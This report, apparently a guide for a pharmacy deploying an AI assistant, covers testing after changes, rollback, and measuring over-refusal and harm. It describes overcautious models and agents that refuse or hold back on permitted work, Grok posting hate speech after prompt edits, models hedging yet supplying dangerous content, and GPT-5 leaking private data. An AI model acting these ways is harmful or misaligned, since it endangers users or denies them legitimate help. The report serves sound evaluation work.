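In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed an update to code separate from the model, which began adding abandoned instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 pm, according to the company's statement, reproduced in *Groks instructies*.

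xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the fault to three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Matching the tone is harmless in a thread about football, but in a thread full of hate speech it led Grok to join in. A reviewer could easily have approved those lines, so a deployer has to test a new prompt on hostile conversations as well as read it.

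xAI said that it normally tests Grok's prompt against the range of personas found on X. It did not explain why those tests failed to prevent this. Perhaps nobody ran them, since neither the model nor the main prompt had changed.

The old code may not be the whole explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. A New York Times test suggests that such edits can affect many answers. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test's questions, mostly through simple changes to the prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

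xAI deleted the old instructions and replayed the threads that had set Grok off. It also said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, according to CBS News. A check of this kind is valuable because it can work even when the prompt is wrong. Deployers should also log the complete prompt that reaches the model, since the copy in their files won't show lines that other code adds later.

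### What to test after a change

| What changed | What the pharmacy should test again | Faults to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, or code that adds to it | All tests, including hostile and distressed conversations | A new tone, or a lost crisis instruction |
| Model version | All tests, plus recent real conversations and paired prompts | New refusals, flattery, unequal treatment |
| Retrieved documents | Questions about every changed document | Old doses, missing warnings, planted instructions |
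| Moderation classifier or threshold | Labelled harmful and acceptable examples | More misses or false alarms |

When documents change, the pharmacy should check separately whether the assistant found the right passage and whether it used the passage correctly. Naveed and colleagues note that otherwise nobody can tell which step caused a bad answer.

A provider's fixes may not reach the deployer. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 model rarely refused harmless requests but handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. A pharmacy that deploys the model writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume it has the fix.

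The best test cases are often past failures. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards) that it found in earlier testing, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. It also built a test set from real conversations that its models had handled poorly, because its standard tests had become too easy, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The pharmacy could add every confirmed failure to its own test set. Like planted prompts, this set can show that an old fault has returned, but not how common faults are in live use.

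Next, the pharmacy can run what Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues call a silent shadow trial, in which the new version answers real questions but customers see only the old version's replies. It can then release the new version to a few customers. If the assistant sends 10,000 replies a week, a 5% release produces 500, which is enough to notice if the assistant has started flattering everyone. But if one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 will be, so a week without a dangerous reply is only weak evidence that the new version is safe.

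### Undoing a change

The pharmacy should save the prompt, model version, documents, classifier and thresholds together as one numbered release so that it can roll back. If it restored only the old model, that model would run with instructions written for the new one. The pharmacy should also ask its provider how long old versions will remain available, and rehearse rolling back.

Restoring old documents can be dangerous. If the new leaflets contain an urgent warning about a medicine, going back to the old ones would remove it. The pharmacy should instead switch off answers about that medicine and show a fixed message telling customers to speak to a pharmacist.

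A rollback doesn't help customers who have already read a bad reply. Staff should search the logs for replies from the faulty release and contact anyone who may have acted on dangerous advice. They should also close any conversations still open, because the faulty replies would otherwise remain in the restored model's input.

### Measuring over-refusal

A deployer can reduce harmful replies by refusing more requests, so it also has to measure over-refusal. A harm classifier doesn't detect over-refusal, and an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect harm score. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that Llama Guard would correctly label a needless refusal "safe".

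XSTest, from 2023, was the first benchmark made to measure over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts. The over-refusal rate counts only refusals of the safe prompts, as *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. In its tests of 32 models, the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026).

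*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models on XSTest's safe prompts, on a hard subset of OR-Bench, and on HarmBench's harmful requests. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two LLM judges agreed.

| | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench-Hard (safe) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
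| Claude Opus 5, model only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including filter blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

OR-Bench-Hard still separates these models, but XSTest has become too easy to do so. A low HarmBench figure doesn't prove that a model gave harmful answers, since the model may have answered only the safe part of a request. The figures for models other than Opus 5 leave out filter blocks, which were much rarer for those models.

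Anthropic's filter caused nearly three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. A deployer that saw only the total might waste weeks rewriting its prompt, so its logs should record whether the model or the filter refused.

Counting phrases such as "I cannot" is a simple way to detect refusals, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* defends it as reproducible. Jordan's results suggest deployers should check it against a judge. Across all the prompts in the study, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, phrase matching gave a rate that was too low, 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

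Models that refuse fewer harmless requests often refuse fewer harmful ones too. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new prompts of both kinds that models could not have memorised. Gemini 3 answered every harmless question but responded safely to only 55.5% of the harmful requests. Claude 3.5 responded safely to 99.3% of the harmful requests but answered only 67.8% of the harmless questions. The trade-off isn't fixed, since Claude 4.5 scored above 93% on both.

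A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model has good judgement or is just cautious. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 biology prompts, in sets of three that described the same task with a benign, borderline or dangerous target. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They also calculated Youden's J, the measure Fiedler applied to LLM judges. A model scores 0 on it if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

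In 2026, some filters have begun to intervene more often and others less often. OpenAI made its cybersecurity filter for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It accepted that this would obstruct some innocent users and let them retry on a weaker model. Anthropic's filter sends some biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. Fewer switches help people trying to understand a lab result, but the figure doesn't show whether the filter now misses more of the dangerous requests.

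Agents can also be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether agents know when to act and when to hold back. They wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, but wrongly went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Many of the cases were designed to provoke needless caution, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work.

### Answering in part

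A model can give a partial answer instead of a full one or a refusal. Suppose a customer who shows no sign of distress asks the pharmacy's assistant how much of a painkiller is dangerous. The assistant could give the leaflet's daily limit and tell her to seek medical help at once if someone has exceeded it, but leave out the amount likely to kill.

OpenAI trains its models to do this using a method called safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the model first learns to reason about the written policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones according to how severe the harm could be. It also rewards indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer alternative. OpenAI reports that, compared with o3, an older model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could have good or bad purposes, made less severe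 mistakes and was considerably more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI found similar benefits in controlled experiments. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

Partial answers are harder to grade than refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models in their study sometimes hedged but still helped with the most dangerous biology tasks. Counting only refusals would miss these answers. Deniz and colleagues saw a larger Gemma 3 model add an ethical preface and then supply the harmful content in full. Reviewers therefore need to judge what a partial answer would enable someone to do, even if it sounds careful.

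### Moderation and lawful speech

Heavy moderation can block help with speech that is generally lawful, such as violent fiction, mockery of politicians and questions about how weapons work, often with no appeal. A few providers supply models to thousands of applications, so one provider's rule can affect every application that uses its models. Companies also have an incentive to refuse too much, because a harmful reply can lead to a lawsuit and a needless refusal rarely does. Governments may influence refusals too. Weidener and colleagues cite research by Pan and Xu, who found that Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models did.

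The usual reply is that a company that declines to write something doesn't stop anyone else from writing it. A pharmacy has no duty to supply political satire. Refusal rates on the same biology prompts also vary enormously between models, which suggests that people refused by one can often get help from another.

That reply is convincing for the pharmacy but weaker for a general assistant that hundreds of millions of people use to write and do research. Many of them won't know that another model would have answered, or even that a company's rule caused the refusal. Products with broader purposes should have narrower prohibitions. The provider of a general assistant should also tell users when a rule has blocked their request, offer an appeal and publish the assistant's over-refusal rates by subject.

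### When the wrong answer is the harm

Accuracy and harm overlap when people act on false information. If the pharmacy's assistant gives the adult dose for a toddler, the reply is incorrect and dangerous. A wrong closing time is rarely dangerous. False legal information can also cost the customer money and make the company liable, as happened to Air Canada over a bereavement fare.

An omission can be just as dangerous. The assistant could describe a painkiller accurately but not mention that it is unsafe with the customer's blood thinner. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues classify such gaps as safety faults, and treat missing information that creates no direct hazard as a usefulness problem. They also recommend rating the severity and likelihood of harm separately from factual accuracy, so one reply can fail on both.

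Safeguards can also distort accuracy scores. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards intervened. A quality team that saw such a drop might blame the model's knowledge instead of the safeguards.

### One scheme for the pharmacy

The pharmacy can run both kinds of monitoring from the same logs. Each entry should contain the moderation layer's records, the conversation, the retrieved documents, the full prompt, the release number and the source of any refusal. Each week, staff could read 300 random replies, 200 that the classifier scored as risky, and 100 refusals. They would record separately whether each reply was correct, omitted a necessary warning, broke the content policy or refused an acceptable request.

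Staff can measure over-refusal with less reading if they review refusals separately. Suppose the assistant refuses 400 requests a week, and staff read 100 of those refusals and find 30 mistaken. The assistant is then wrongly refusing about 120 requests a week, but the random sample of 300 replies would include only about four of them. Staff still need the random sample to find vague replies that avoid the question without openly refusing.

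| Measure | How often | What blocks a release | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | LLM judge nightly, staff weekly | A wrong dose or missing warning in the tests, or a clear fall in correct answers | Pharmacist the same day for medical errors, editor for the rest |
| Harm | Automatic check on every reply, staff weekly | Any failure in the crisis tests | On-call pharmacist, within minutes |
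| Bias | Paired prompts monthly and before each release | A gap that a second test confirms | Product manager and legal adviser, within a week |
| Over-refusal | Staff weekly, test questions before each release | A clear rise in refusals of acceptable questions | Product manager, within a week, or the same day for urgent medical questions |
| Missing checks | Continuously | Any check that doesn't run | Engineer on duty, within minutes |

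These limits and intervals are only examples. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues advise teams to set limits based on their product's risks, and Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. The pharmacy checks for harm most often because a customer in danger can't wait for a weekly review, and for bias less often because a reliable comparison requires many replies.

The pharmacy should allow one exception to the release rules. If the assistant is giving dangerous advice, staff may need to tighten a filter immediately, even though the assistant will then refuse more questions that are harmless. That change should expire after a week unless someone reviews and renews it.

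Naveed and colleagues found that tools largely automate detecting problems, while people still do much of the investigating and fixing. The pharmacy therefore needs a named person on every shift, including weekends, who can roll back a release without calling a meeting.

### Why one overall score misleads

A manager may want to combine these measures into one number, but that number can rise while the assistant becomes more dangerous. In this invented example, the overall score is a simple average:

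| | Old release | New release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct replies | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Replies that break no harm rule | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Acceptable requests answered | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Overall score | 96.3% | 97.5% |

The overall score improves by 1.2 points, but harmful replies rise from 10 to 50 a week. The pharmacy would have to give harm more than ten times the weight of each other measure for the score to fall. Even then, a large enough improvement in correctness could outweigh the extra harm. A separate limit on harmful replies prevents this.

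Averaging can mislead even when every test is supposedly about safety. Deniz and colleagues examined a public ranking that averages nine safety tests, seven of which measure whether models refuse harmful requests and two whether their output contains harmful language. They compared this ranking with one from their new prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was −0.016 for all nine tests but 0.670 for the seven refusal tests. The refusal tests had an advantage because the new prompts also measured how models respond to harmful requests. Still, a deployer choosing a model by the overall average would have learned almost nothing about how it handles such requests.

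Even a score for a single kind of harm can hide a serious weakness. In the same study, GPT-5 revealed no private data when prompted to act as a database agent, but revealed it in 93.4% of cases when asked to paraphrase a confidential document. A pharmacy whose assistant can read customers' records should therefore report each of these tests separately.
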